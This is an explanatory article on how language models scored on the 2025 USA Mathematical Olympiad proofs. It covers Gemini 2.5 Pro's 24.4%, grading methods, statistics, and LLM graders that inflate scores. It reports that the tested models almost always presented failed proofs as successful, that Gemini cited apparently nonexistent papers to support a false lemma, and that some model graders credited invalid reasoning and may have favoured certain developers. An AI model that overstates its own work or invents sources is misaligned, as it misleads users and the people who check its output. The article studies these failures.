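# Gemini 2.5 Pro's 24% on the proofs of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

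## The 2025 olympiad test and the first scores below 5%

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is a proof-writing contest for high school students, the last round of a series that the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs every year. In March 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and at INSAIT, an institute of Sofia University, gave that year's six problems to several large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Human experts graded the proofs, and every model scored below 5%. By 2 April a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored 24.4% on the same problems.

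### Answers and proofs

The 2025 contest took place on 19 and 20 March. According to Bajnok, Berman and Treviño's *Report on the 54th Annual USA Mathematical Olympiad*, 308 students took part. They had four and a half hours each day to solve three problems. Each problem was worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42, and 14 points were enough for an honorable mention, according to MAA's *2025 USAMO Awardees* (2025).

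To qualify for the USAMO, most students first have to do well on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The MAA gives contestants three hours for 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A short program can grade the AIME by checking each answer against the correct number, since the student's method doesn't affect the score. USAMO graders have to read each solution because they award points for the argument.

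Problem 5 of the 2025 contest shows how much harder it can be to prove an answer than to find it. Every entry in row n of Pascal's triangle is raised to the power k, and the sum of the results is divided by n + 1. The task is to find every k that gives a whole number for all n. The answer is the even numbers, which a few minutes of trying small cases will suggest. Half of the proof is also easy. Row 2 is 1, 2, 1, so the sum is 2 + 2^k, which leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3 when k is odd. The hard half is showing that every even k works for every n. Bajnok and colleagues start from a sum that is clearly divisible by n + 1 and turn it into the required sum in steps, each of which adds a multiple of n + 1. Of the 286 students who handed in a solution, 129 got exactly 1 point and 74 got all 7. Many of the 129 probably had the right answer, which would have earned full marks on the AIME.

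### Why the problems had to be new

The researchers behind the test run MathArena, a project that evaluates AI models on mathematics contests as soon as the problems are released. They do this to avoid contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. Language models learn from web text that includes many old contest problems with worked solutions, so a high score on an old contest may be partly due to memorization.

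The project's own paper, *MathArena* (2025), estimates how much models gain when a contest's problems are already online. It compares each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using the spread of human results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Most models scored 10% to 20% higher on the older contest than expected, and an early version of Alibaba's QwQ scored nearly 60% higher. New contests don't remove the risk completely, because their writers sometimes reinvent existing problems. Eight of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME were already online in similar form, though these were mostly easy and did not change the overall results.

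The best models of early 2025 still matched the best students on fresh final-answer tests. OpenAI's o3-mini got 86.7% on the 2025 AIME, a little above the 84.4% that the *MathArena* paper gives for the top 1% of human contestants, and OpenAI's o1 got 81.7%. Other models were well behind. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, got 49.2%.

All of these were reasoning models, which write out a long stretch of working before they answer. *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), Google's announcement of Gemini 2.5 Pro, describes them as "capable of reasoning through their thoughts before responding". Much of their skill comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer the developers already know. It has to put each final answer in a marked box so that a program can find it and compare it with the known one. Training then makes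 the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to a match.

This kind of reward depends only on the final answer. An attempt that guesses the right answer from a pattern in three small cases gets the same reward as one with a complete proof. This is a good way to train a model for the AIME, but it isn't obvious that it would teach the model to prove anything, and nobody had checked on a contest like the USAMO.

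### The first scores

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested six reasoning models on the problems within hours of their release. They prompted the models to give a thorough answer with every step of the proof, and warned that human judges would grade it and that the result alone would not be enough. Each model made four attempts at each problem, and experts graded the attempts using a list of steps that earned points. The team added xAI's Grok 3 after the first round.

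| Model | Developer | AIME 2025 | USAMO 2025, out of 42 | USAMO 2025, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 70.0% | 2.0 | 4.8% |
| Grok 3 | xAI | – | 2.0 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Thinking | Google | 53.3% | 1.8 | 4.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 49.2% | 1.5 | 3.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 65.8% | 1.2 | 2.9% |
| o1-pro | OpenAI | – | 1.2 | 2.9% |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | 86.7% | 0.9 | 2.1% |

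The model with the best AIME score in the table came last on the USAMO. But according to the *MathArena* paper, the seven models are statistically indistinguishable because there were only six problems and the scores were so close to zero. QwQ and o1-pro got the same score, although running the whole test cost 42 cents with QwQ and about $203 with o1-pro.

Nearly all the points came from small amounts of partial credit. The six models in the first round produced 144 solutions, none of them perfect. Grok 3 brought the total to 168 and added the only perfect solution, in one attempt at Problem 1. That attempt accounts for about seven of the eight points Grok 3 scored across its four runs. Problem 1 was not hard by the contest's standards, and 161 of the 308 students got full marks on it.

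The median student scored 15 out of 42, or 35.7%, far above these models' scores. Students qualify for the USAMO by doing well on earlier rounds, including the AIME, so the *MathArena* paper warns against comparing the two contests. A keen student picked at random might well have scored close to zero too. o3-mini's result is odd because a student with its AIME score could usually write at least one decent proof.

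### How the proofs went wrong

For each failed solution, the graders noted the first step that was wrong or not properly justified, and classified the error as one of logic, assumption, creativity, or algebra and arithmetic. Petrov and colleagues give an example of each.

Logical errors were the most common. Problem 2 concerns a polynomial whose every factor of a certain degree has a zero coefficient, and asks for a proof that the polynomial has a nonreal root. Claude 3.7 assumed that all the roots were real and tried to find a factor with no zero coefficients. It correctly showed that if swapping one root for another leaves the same coefficient at zero, then a related quantity must also be zero. Having shown this for only one such quantity, it wrote "Continuing this logic" and declared that all of them were zero, which is impossible. The official solution reaches a similar point, with two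 neighbouring coefficients equal to zero, but then needs a careful count of sign changes to reach a contradiction. Claude skipped this step, which is the hard part of the problem. The graders often found gaps like this, and o3-mini often called crucial steps "trivial".

An error of assumption is the use of an unproven or false claim in a proof. The task in Problem 4 is to prove that a point C is the midpoint of XY, where X and Y lie on a certain circle. In one solution, o3-mini assumed that C lies outside that circle. The midpoint of a chord is always inside the circle, so this assumption contradicted the statement to be proved.

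The graders classed an error as "Creativity" when a model took a fundamentally wrong approach to a problem. In Problem 3, Alice picks a rule for joining cities with roads, Bob then places infinitely many cities, and Alice wins if the roads connect all the cities without crossing. Most models, including o3-mini, argued that Bob wins, but Alice can win by joining two cities exactly when the angle between them, measured from every other city, is acute. Two crossing roads would then be the diagonals of a quadrilateral with four acute angles, which cannot exist. Proving that the roads connect all the cities takes a further argument. All seven models averaged 0.0 on this problem. Trying again rarely helped, because a model tended to take the same wrong approach in all four attempts.

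The models' arithmetic was mostly good, though DeepSeek-R1's was the weakest. On Problem 5, R1 tested k = 4 with n = 7, got a sum of 1,894,391, and ruled out k = 4 because that number is not divisible by 8. The correct sum is 3,395,016, which is divisible by 8. R1 could have caught the error without redoing the calculation, because the entries in row 7 of Pascal's triangle come in equal pairs, so the sum must be even.

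Some of the mistakes look like effects of training on final answers, since generalizing from one example is a sensible method when only the answer counts. Flash-Thinking's attempted proof of Problem 2 worked through a single polynomial, with roots 1, 2, 3 and so on, and then generalized the conclusion to all the polynomials in the problem.

The clearest case is QwQ on Problem 5. It correctly concluded that k must be even. It then reasoned that the problem required a boxed answer, that "the minimal solution is typically expected", and that the answer was therefore 2, though it wrote in the same passage that the strictly correct answer was all even positive integers. Neither the problem nor the prompt required a boxed answer. Petrov and colleagues blame the training, and it's hard to think of a better explanation. Flash-Thinking did something similar on Problem 6, which asks only for a proof.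 After abandoning several approaches, it ended its attempt with "The final answer is Yes".

The graders were more worried that the models did not report failure, whereas a student who can't solve an olympiad problem usually knows it. According to the first version of the paper, all the models consistently claimed success. A later version changes this to almost always, with the exception of two attempts by OpenAI's o3, which the team tested later. Even that slightly overstates the pattern, since the Flash-Thinking attempt at Problem 6 includes the remark that "further investigation is needed" just before its final "Yes". Still, a reader who trusted the models' own accounts would have believed nearly all of the 168 solutions, of which one was fully correct.

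### Two weeks in March and April

The low scores were soon out of date. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, five days after the contest ended. Petrov and colleagues posted their paper on the preprint server arXiv on 27 March, but it did not include the model. On 2 April a Hacker News user, alphabetting (2025), linked to the new result on MathArena's site in a post titled *Gemini 2.5 gets 24.4% on MathArena USAMO beating previous top score*. Petrov and colleagues revised their paper on 6 April and twice more that month.

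The jump came six days after the paper and about two weeks after the contest. Google released the model before the paper appeared, so it can't have built the model in response. But the model did come out after the contest, and MathArena's leaderboard puts a warning sign on models released after a contest. Petrov and colleagues report Gemini's result in the abstract of the paper's last revision, dated 30 April, and still conclude that current models are inadequate for rigorous mathematical reasoning.

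The best-known reaction to the first scores also came after Gemini's 24.4%. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published it on 5 April, three days after Gemini's score became public. In *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, Davis and Marcus (2025) call the results "dismal" and discuss only the six models of the first round.

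The omission leaves Davis and Marcus's main complaint largely intact, because it isn't about the scores. They write that many professional mathematicians would struggle with these problems and that failing at them is no disgrace. They object to confident proofs with holes in them, which users will probably trust. They contrast this with AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system whose proofs go through a formal checker, so it may fail to find a proof but can't present a wrong one as correct. When Lucas Nestler, an AI researcher, claimed that the paper's results were faked and posted an o3 proof of Problem 2 as evidence, Davis and Marcus replied that this proof was also invalid. They granted that better prompts might raise the scores, but they had seen no evidence that any prompt would get a model to say "I give up".

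Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, written after that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, recounts its author's more hopeful view from March that models like o3-mini already seemed to have much of the raw material for these problems, and that minor improvements could probably get them there.

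## The human-graded test that gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 24%

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the same six problems as the earlier models, and human experts graded its proofs with the same schemes. It got 41 of the 168 points available over four attempts at each problem. All but one of those points came from two problems.

### From prompt to grade

Petrov and colleagues used one prompt for every model and every problem. They asked for a full proof in LaTeX, the typesetting language that mathematicians use, and warned the model that skipping important steps would lower its grade. The prompt contained no worked example and no part of the grading scheme. The team kept the developers' default settings and limited Gemini's reasoning to 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Because language models write something different on each run, a model's score is the average of its four attempts.

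The team then removed the model's name and its preliminary reasoning, and converted the rest to a PDF. The four judges had each either been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of selection for one. Before grading, they received written guidelines and did a trial run on three problems from the 2024 USAMO, which cleared up a few small misunderstandings. Each judge took three of the six problems, so two judges graded each problem independently, as in a similar system used at the IMO.

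The team had no official grading schemes, so it wrote its own. It collected solutions from online forums, mainly the contest mathematics site Art of Problem Solving, and the judges checked them before the team divided them into steps worth points. A proof that took a different route could still earn points, at the judges' discretion. The judges had to justify any partial credit in writing, and MathArena published their notes, so readers can check and dispute individual grades.

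Grading this way takes a lot of expert time. The last version of the paper covers eleven models, which required 528 separate readings of 264 solutions to just six problems. Petrov and colleagues list both the grading time and the small number of problems as limitations.

### What a proof of Problem 1 had to contain

Gemini earned most of its points on Problem 1. For fixed positive integers k and d, the solver must prove that if n is odd and large enough, every digit of n^k in base 2n is greater than d. For example, when n = 11 and k = 3, n^k is 1331 and the base is 22. Since 1331 = 2 × 484 + 16 × 22 + 11, the digits are 2, 16 and 11.

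The scheme gives 1 point for a formula for each digit. Counting from the right and starting at i = 0, the digit is

a_i = ⌊n^k / (2n)^i⌋ mod 2n.

The formula divides n^k by (2n)^i, drops the fractional part, and takes the remainder on division by 2n. This is standard, but it doesn't help much yet, because the remainder can be anything from 0 to 2n − 1.

The next step is worth 3 points, the most of any. It reverses the order of the two operations, so that the remainder comes first and the rounding second:

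a_i = ⌊(n^k mod (2n)^(i+1)) / (2n)^i⌋.

For the middle digit of 1331, the first formula rounds 1331/22 = 60.5 down to 60, then takes the remainder on division by 22, which is 16. The second takes the remainder of 1331 on division by 484, which is 363, then rounds 363/22 = 16.5 down to 16. Both give 16, but the second also produces 363, which is useful because it equals 3 × 11².

A lower bound on the digits earns 2 more points. For i less than k, n^k and (2n)^(i+1) are both multiples of n^(i+1), so the remainder when the first is divided by the second is too. The remainder can't be zero, because n^k is odd and (2n)^(i+1) is even. It is therefore at least n^(i+1), so the digit is at least ⌊n/2^i⌋.

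The last point is for completing the proof. The bound gets weaker as i grows, so the proof has to limit the number of digits. Since n^k is less than (2n)^k, it has at most k digits, and the weakest bound is ⌊n/2^(k−1)⌋. This is greater than d whenever n is greater than 2^(k−1) × (d + 1), so that number works as the threshold for "large enough". A solution loses the point if it includes the right threshold but no proof that n^k has at most k digits.

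The result can also be proved by induction on k, without the formula that earns the first point. Multiplying n^k by n is the same as multiplying it by 2n, which puts a zero on the end in base 2n, and then halving. The induction follows the digits through these two steps. If such a proof stopped halfway, the judges would have to decide how many points it earned, which is one reason to have judges who have written olympiad proofs themselves.

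A proof earns four of the seven points for rewriting the digits, before it uses the fact that n is odd. Even so, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7, o1-pro and o3-mini each averaged only 0.5 on this problem, while Gemini averaged 6.5.

### Where the 41 points came from

| Problem | Gemini's average, out of 7 | Points over four attempts, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 26 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | about 0.25 | 1 |
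| 4 | 3.5 | 14 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | about 10.25, out of 42 | 41, out of 168 |

Petrov and colleagues count an attempt as correct if it scored at least 6 points, and six of Gemini's 24 attempts did. Four of these must have been at Problem 1 and two at Problem 4, because three correct attempts at Problem 4 would have earned at least 18 points, and Gemini's four attempts there earned 14 in total. The other two attempts at Problem 4 earned at most 2 points between them. So Gemini's attempts nearly always either solved the problem or earned almost no points.

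The published totals differ slightly. A total of 41 points over four attempts averages 10.25 out of 42, or 24.4%, and the last version of the paper rounds the average to 10.3. The earlier table has 10.1, with 0.1 for Problem 3, although the text beside it has 24.4%. One judge probably gave a single point to one attempt at Problem 3 and the other gave none, so averaging their scores would make the total 10.125. The "25%" in the abstract is rounded up.

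The choice of problems matters far more. Without Problem 1, Gemini has 15 of 140 points, or 10.7%, and DeepSeek-R1 has 4.3%, so Gemini's score falls from about five times R1's to two and a half times. Without Problems 1 and 4, Gemini has 1 point out of 112. On the remaining four problems, Claude 3.7 averaged 1.1 points out of 28 and o1-pro 0.6, both more than Gemini's 0.25. These are small amounts of partial credit, and I would not conclude from them that Claude was better at hard problems. But Gemini's score shows no sign of progress on the hard problems.

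Problems 1 and 4 open the two days of the contest, and the opening problems are usually the easiest. The rise from under 5% to 24.4% therefore came from finishing the easier problems. That is a real change, since the earlier models had produced one perfect solution in 168 attempts. Gemini still scored below the median student's 15 points.

Gemini solved Problem 4, a geometry problem, by calculation. Petrov and colleagues found nine correct solutions among the 44 attempts by their eleven models, and all nine used calculation rather than a synthetic argument, which reasons from angles, circles and similar triangles. One possible calculation puts the line BC on the x-axis, with the foot of the altitude from A at the origin. The circle in the problem then has an explicit equation, and setting y = 0 gives a quadratic whose roots are the positions of X and Y. If the roots add up to twice the x-coordinate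 of C, then C is the midpoint of XY.

The team finds this worrying, because such calculations rarely work on harder problems and do little to explain why a result is true. A correct calculation is still a proof, though, so the score shouldn't be marked down. Most of the failed attempts used the same method but didn't give a coherent step-by-step account, so the improvement from 0 to 7 probably came more from carrying out a long calculation and writing it up than from seeing something new in the diagram. The *MathArena* paper reports the same habit on final-answer geometry, where coordinates let even weaker models solve the simpler problems.

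### Invented papers and boxed proofs

When Gemini was stuck, it often made a distinctive mistake, citing theorems from papers that don't seem to exist. All four of its attempts at Problem 6 contain references that the judges could not find.

In Problem 6, n people must share cupcakes arranged in a circle. Each person can divide the circle into n stretches of neighbouring cupcakes, each worth at least 1 by that person's own scores. The task is to prove that the cupcakes can be shared out so that everyone gets at least 1 by their own scores. In one attempt, Gemini relied on a "Fair Partition Lemma". It called the lemma a known result and attributed it to a 2021 paper with an emoji in its title or a 2019 paper on dividing "a discrete item".

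The lemma is the problem without the condition that each person's n groups of cupcakes must be stretches of neighbours. If it were true, there would be nothing left to prove, but in 2014 the computer scientists Ariel Procaccia and Junxing Wang showed that with three or more people the required division doesn't always exist. Gemini had thus assumed a false statement, stronger than the one it had to prove, and backed it with a reference. A reader who didn't know the subject would have had to search for the paper to find the error.

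Petrov and colleagues suspect that Gemini learned this in training with internet access, and that it makes up a plausible source when it can't look one up. The judges gave all four attempts at Problem 6 zero, so Gemini gained no points from the invented sources.

Gemini's presentation was also poor. Some solutions included some of its preliminary reasoning. In one attempt at Problem 1, it finished its proof, checked the example of 1331 in base 22, and then put an entire proof inside the box meant for a final answer. This looks like an effect of training on final answers, which also led QwQ to box the number 2 on Problem 5, though in Gemini's case it only made the solution harder to read.

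### How much six problems can settle

In the *MathArena* paper, the team estimates the uncertainty of a score by treating each answer as a coin toss that comes up correct with probability p. For N answers the variance of the average is p(1 − p)/N, which gives a 95% interval of

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N).

The paper's intervals for the AIME count all four attempts at each question, so the same method gives N = 24 for the USAMO. With p = 0.244, the margin is 17 percentage points, and the interval is already very wide, from about 7% to 42%. Partial credit violates the coin-toss assumption, but only slightly here, because Gemini's attempts were close to all or nothing.

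A worse problem is that the formula is valid only if the 24 attempts were independent, and they plainly weren't. Gemini solved Problem 1 in all four attempts but never solved Problems 2, 3, 5 or 6 in sixteen attempts combined. If every attempt had an independent one-in-four chance of success, the probability of solving a given problem all four times would be 1 in 256. Attempts at the same problem share its difficulty and often the model's approach, so a fourth attempt adds much less information than a new problem would.

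At the other extreme, counting only the six problems (N = 6) gives an interval from −10% to 59%. The interval includes negative scores, which are impossible, because the formula relies on the average following a bell curve. That is a bad approximation with six data points and a score this near zero.

Gemini's score depended partly on luck in its attempts, but more on luck in the choice of problems. If it had taken the same six problems again, most of the variation would have come from Problem 4, which it solved half the time. It would have scored about 16% if all four attempts at that problem had failed, and about 33% if all four had been perfect. If the first problem had been too hard for Gemini to start, the same model would have scored 9%. Repeated attempts at the original six problems would not have revealed this.

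The MathArena team compares models with a paired permutation test. For Gemini and DeepSeek-R1, the test pairs each of Gemini's attempts with one of R1's at the same problem and adds up the differences in score. Gemini is ahead by 33 points, 41 to 8. If the two models were equally good, it wouldn't matter which score in a pair belonged to which model. So a program simulates a coin toss for each pair, swaps the two scores on heads, and adds up the differences again. It repeats this many times to estimate the gaps that chance alone produces. If fewer than 5% of these gaps are as large as the real one, the difference counts as significant.

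Repeating this for every pair of models gives each model a range of possible ranks. Its best rank is one plus the number of models that significantly beat it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number it significantly beats. In May 2025, with ten models tested, the *MathArena* paper could place only Gemini and OpenAI's o3 in the top three with 95% confidence. The last version of *Proof or Bluff?* separates a top four (Gemini, o3, o4-mini and a newer DeepSeek-R1) from most of the other models, but it can't put the four in order.

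Even this may be too confident, because the test also treats attempts at the same problem as separate evidence. When each problem is counted once, Gemini and the original R1 differ on only three of the six, and Gemini is ahead on all three. Random swaps would produce that result one time in eight, which is well short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Gemini was almost certainly better at Problem 1, where it scored 6.5 and the best of the earlier models scored 2.0, but the 2025 contest can't show how far that advantage extends to other problems. The MathArena team reached a similar view in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper on the project, which treats small proof contests as a way to follow the field's progress and not as a reliable way to compare models.

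### Could the score have been too high?

Petrov and colleagues added Gemini and Grok 3 after the first round of grading, and they acknowledge that the two models' solutions were not fully anonymous. A judge who knew that a solution came from Google's new model might have graded it more generously or more harshly.

I doubt that this made much difference. Grok 3 had the same treatment and still got under 5%. The grading schemes give points for particular steps, and two judges read every solution. Of Gemini's 41 points, 40 came from problems on which it produced complete or nearly complete proofs. Generous judges can give a 7 to a proof that deserves a 6, but both would have to make a serious mistake to give a 7 to a worthless one.

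The release date also raises the concern that Gemini had seen the problems in training, but the team's own papers conflict on when it was released. The last version of *Proof or Bluff?* says Gemini 2.5 Pro was available before the problems became public. *Beyond Benchmarks* says the best model released before the contest scored just below 5% on it, which is only true if Gemini came out afterwards.

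The dates support the later paper, since Kavukcuoglu announced Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, five days after the contest, and the version MathArena tested has "03-25" in its name. The model must have existed in some form a little earlier, because Kavukcuoglu also reported that it had gone straight to the top of LMArena, which ranks models by people's votes between their answers, and votes take time to collect. But this doesn't prove that Google had finished training it by 19 March.

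So the test doesn't meet MathArena's own standard for ruling out contamination. Actual contamination still seems unlikely, because Google would have had to add the problems to the training data and finish the model within five days. Contamination would also probably have raised Gemini's scores on more problems. Forum users had posted solutions to Problems 2, 3, 5 and 6 too, yet Gemini got one point on Problem 3 and none on the others. For Problem 6, it invented a paper that supposedly contained a proof, which it would have been less likely to do if it had memorized one.

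## What happens when language models grade the proofs

If language models had graded the 2025 proofs, Gemini's jump would have nearly or entirely disappeared. Petrov and colleagues had three models re-grade the proofs their human judges had already scored. They began with OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, and later added OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025.

For each problem, the model graders received the grading scheme, a correct solution and a sample grading of that solution. Their instructions were to award points for each item in the scheme, explain why, and check that every step was present and rigorous.

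### The same proofs with different graders

The table gives the average totals, out of 42, for Gemini and the seven earlier models.

| Proofs by | Human judges | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.3 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 19.3 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| Flash-Thinking | 1.8 | 4.4 | 14.1 | 10.5 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 18.4 | 19.0 |
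| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 18.8 | 23.8 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 21.0 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 17.1 | 19.5 |

The human judges gave Gemini five times as many points as DeepSeek-R1, while o3-mini scored the two 0.3 points apart. Its highest score, 23.8, went to QwQ, an earlier model, and it scored Gemini slightly lower. Claude 3.7 also scored Gemini below an earlier model, o1-pro. With o4-mini as the grader, Gemini beat all seven other models, but by only one point.

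Petrov and colleagues write that the model graders inflated scores by a factor of up to 22. The largest ratio in their results is for o3-mini, which gave its own proofs 19.5 points where the human graders gave 0.9. That ratio is so large partly because the human score is close to zero. In points, o3-mini's grading raised QwQ's score the most, by 22.6, and raised Gemini's by 9.3. The gap between the models closed because o3-mini gave nine of the eleven models in the full results between 18 and 24 points regardless of their human scores, so the worst proofs gained the most.

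The graders often gave points for wrong or unjustified reasoning. Petrov and colleagues suspect that presentation also affected the scores. Grok 3 and Flash-Thinking got the lowest scores from o3-mini, perhaps because they tend to put several solutions into one attempt or set them out chaotically. The team thinks QwQ got the highest because its attempts were simpler and easier to follow. That explanation is doubtful, because elsewhere in the paper they describe QwQ's solutions, like Flash-Thinking's, as often chaotic and barely interpretable.

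### Did o4-mini favour OpenAI?

o4-mini was the closest of the three to the human judges. Across all eleven models, its totals averaged 9.4 points, compared with 4.6 from the humans, 17.5 from Claude 3.7 and 18.7 from o3-mini. But it was much more generous to some models than to others. It gave o1-pro 12.8 points where the humans gave 1.2, and Claude 3.7 only 2.0 where the humans gave 1.5.

To test for favouritism, Petrov and colleagues subtracted the human score from the grader's score for every solution, and then calculated

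gap = (average difference for OpenAI's solutions) − (average difference for all other solutions).

The team then ran a permutation test like the one it uses to compare models. A program shuffled the label "OpenAI" among the solutions 10,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. A real gap counts as significant if it is above the 95th percentile of the shuffled gaps.

According to the main text of the paper, o4-mini gave OpenAI's solutions 41.3% more points, Claude 3.7 gave them 8.1% more, and o3-mini gave them 3.7% fewer. The appendix defines these figures as the 95th percentile of the shuffled gaps, divided by the grader's average score. The two accounts can't both be right, because the 95th percentile measures how large a gap chance can produce, not the grader's bias. It should also be positive, since the shuffled gaps centre on zero, yet the figure for o3-mini is negative.

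The actual gaps can be calculated from the published totals. On average, o4-mini added 8.5 points to the totals of OpenAI's four models and 2.8 to those of the other seven. The difference of 5.7 points is 60% of o4-mini's average score. The same calculation gives 27% for Claude 3.7 and 10% for o3-mini, so all three gaps are between 14 and 19 percentage points above the published figures. The team may have subtracted the 95th percentile from each gap and published only the part too large to attribute to chance. If so, o3-mini slightly favored OpenAI's models rather than marking them down, though by no more than chance could explain.

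Because one model's 24 solutions resemble each other, shuffling whole models is a stricter check than shuffling single solutions. Of the 330 ways to pick four models out of eleven, only three, including the real one, give a gap as large as o4-mini's, so the evidence against o4-mini holds up. For Claude 3.7 the count is 22 out of 330, which is just short of significance.

It is less clear that o4-mini favored o3-mini and o1-pro because they are also OpenAI models. Petrov and colleagues found that these two wrote clearer solutions than most of the other models, and a clear but wrong proof may be easier to mistake for a correct one. Claude 3.7, which is not an OpenAI model, also favored them, which again suggests that the writing was the reason. Either way, Petrov and colleagues conclude that o4-mini can't be trusted as the only grader.

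### What a better grader needs

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, October 2025) is a larger study of which kinds of help make a model grader more accurate. It uses 435 proofs of 145 problems from six contests, including the USAMO and the IMO. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and a newer version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote the proofs, and five experts scored them from 0 to 7. When more than one expert scored the same proof, their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

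The study then compared six models as graders, with and without a grading scheme and a correct solution. Without either, o3 scored proofs 0.92 points too high on average. Its scores were most inflated for the worst proofs, averaging 1.7 points too high for those that the experts had scored between 0 and 2. With both, o3's scores were almost right on average, though individual scores could still be well off. The grading scheme accounted for most of the improvement.

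Even with both kinds of help, o4-mini, a weaker model, gave 0.76 points too many per proof, or about 4.6 over a six-problem contest. In Petrov and colleagues' test, it gave 4.8 too many. The proofs were different, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that o4-mini's overgrading on the USAMO was normal for that model.

The best grader in the study ran o3 five times and took the median score. It was off by 0.93 points on average and came within one point of the experts on 77.7% of proofs, about ten percentage points below the experts' agreement with each other. A single run of o3 was nearly as good, with an average error of 0.98. The proofs that the best grader scored too high typically followed the structure of the grading scheme or used impressive techniques while their central claim was false.

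Ma and colleagues first gave the model graders the same grading schemes as the experts. When they replaced these with newly generated schemes, o3's accuracy fell, even though the experts had not followed theirs strictly. So a model grader needs a good scheme, preferably the one the human graders use.

### The jury for the 2026 olympiad

*Beyond Benchmarks* describes how the MathArena team graded the 2026 USAMO, with models grading first and humans checking the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the grading schemes from several reference solutions, a method taken from Ma and colleagues. Some drafts were so rigid that they excluded small variations on a valid proof, and the team heavily revised most of the drafts. Small wording problems still misled the model graders and caused much of their disagreement with the humans.

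Gemini then rewrote every proof in a standard format. It was told to remove repetition and tidy the LaTeX without changing the mathematics, and the team checked by hand that it had done so. The standard format should reduce the influence of presentation, which Petrov and colleagues suspected had distorted scores in 2025. The graders could also run code to test long calculations numerically.

The jury consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. If their scores for an attempt were within two points of each other, the lowest one counted. Otherwise each grader received all three evaluations and scored the attempt again, and the lowest new score counted. The team had intended a one-point threshold, but a bug set it at two, so scores of 7, 6 and 5 became a 5 without a second round.

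The team took the lowest score because, in its experience, model graders are too generous. Taking the lowest score also limits self-preference, since a model that overrates its own proofs can't raise their final scores unless the other two graders overrate them too.

Taking the lowest score rejects more good proofs than a majority vote does. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) measured this with three cheap open-weight models on 1,000 olympiad proofs that humans had already graded. A proof needed at least 6 of the 7 points to pass. When all three models had to pass a proof, which amounts to taking the lowest score, they accepted 78% of the proofs that humans had passed, compared with 91% under a majority vote. But the stricter rule also accepted fewer bad proofs. Humans had passed 86% of the proofs it accepted, compared with 74% for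 the majority vote. Overall agreement with the humans was about the same, at 88% for the stricter rule and 86% for the majority vote. Humans had failed 66% of the proofs, so failing every proof would have achieved 66% agreement.

After the jury had finished, the MathArena team reviewed every solution by hand, using the graders' explanations to speed up the work. On the two geometry problems, where many solutions were pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the three graders had between them found every flaw, and mainly checked that the same flaw received the same deduction in each solution. They would probably not have caught an error there that all three graders missed.

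| Graded by | GPT-5.4's proofs | Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs | Claude Opus 4.6's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury, after human review | 95.2% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Jury alone | 95.2% | 73.8% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.8% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 80.4% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.2% | 85.7% | 66.1% |

Each model could earn up to 168 points, as in 2025, and the jury's totals for Gemini and Opus were each one point below the reviewed scores. GPT-5.4 came just as close when grading alone. Both did far better than any model grader in 2025, but the comparison favors the newer graders because the reviewers saw their reasoning before settling on a score. Judges working from scratch might have disagreed more. GPT-5.4 probably benefits the most, because the reviewers were checking the lowest score, which usually comes from the strictest grader.

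### Self-preference or general generosity?

Gemini gave its own proofs 85.7% when they deserved 74.4%, and Opus gave its own 58.9% when they deserved 47.0%. Self-preference does not seem to explain this, because Gemini inflated the grades of Opus's proofs by more than it inflated its own. It gave Opus's proofs 66.1%, which was also higher than the grade Opus gave them.

A grader can only be generous where a proof has lost points, so it helps to compare the share of lost points that each grader gave back. After review, Opus's proofs had lost 89 of 168 points and Gemini's had lost 43. Opus gave back 20 of its own 89 lost points (about 22%) and 10 of Gemini's 43 (about 23%), so by this measure it didn't favour itself. Gemini gave back 19 of its own 43 (44%) and 32 of Opus's 89 (36%). That might be a mild preference for its own work, but 24 attempts per model are too few to be sure, and most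 of the inflation comes from generosity towards both models' proofs.

Ma and colleagues' results are also mixed. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro over-scored its own proofs by 1.42 points on average and DeepSeek-R1's by 0.45, and it slightly under-scored o3's. But R1 over-scored Gemini's proofs by 0.96 points and its own by 0.99, so Gemini's mistakes seem to have been hard for other models to catch too. o3 graded its own proofs more harshly than the other models'.

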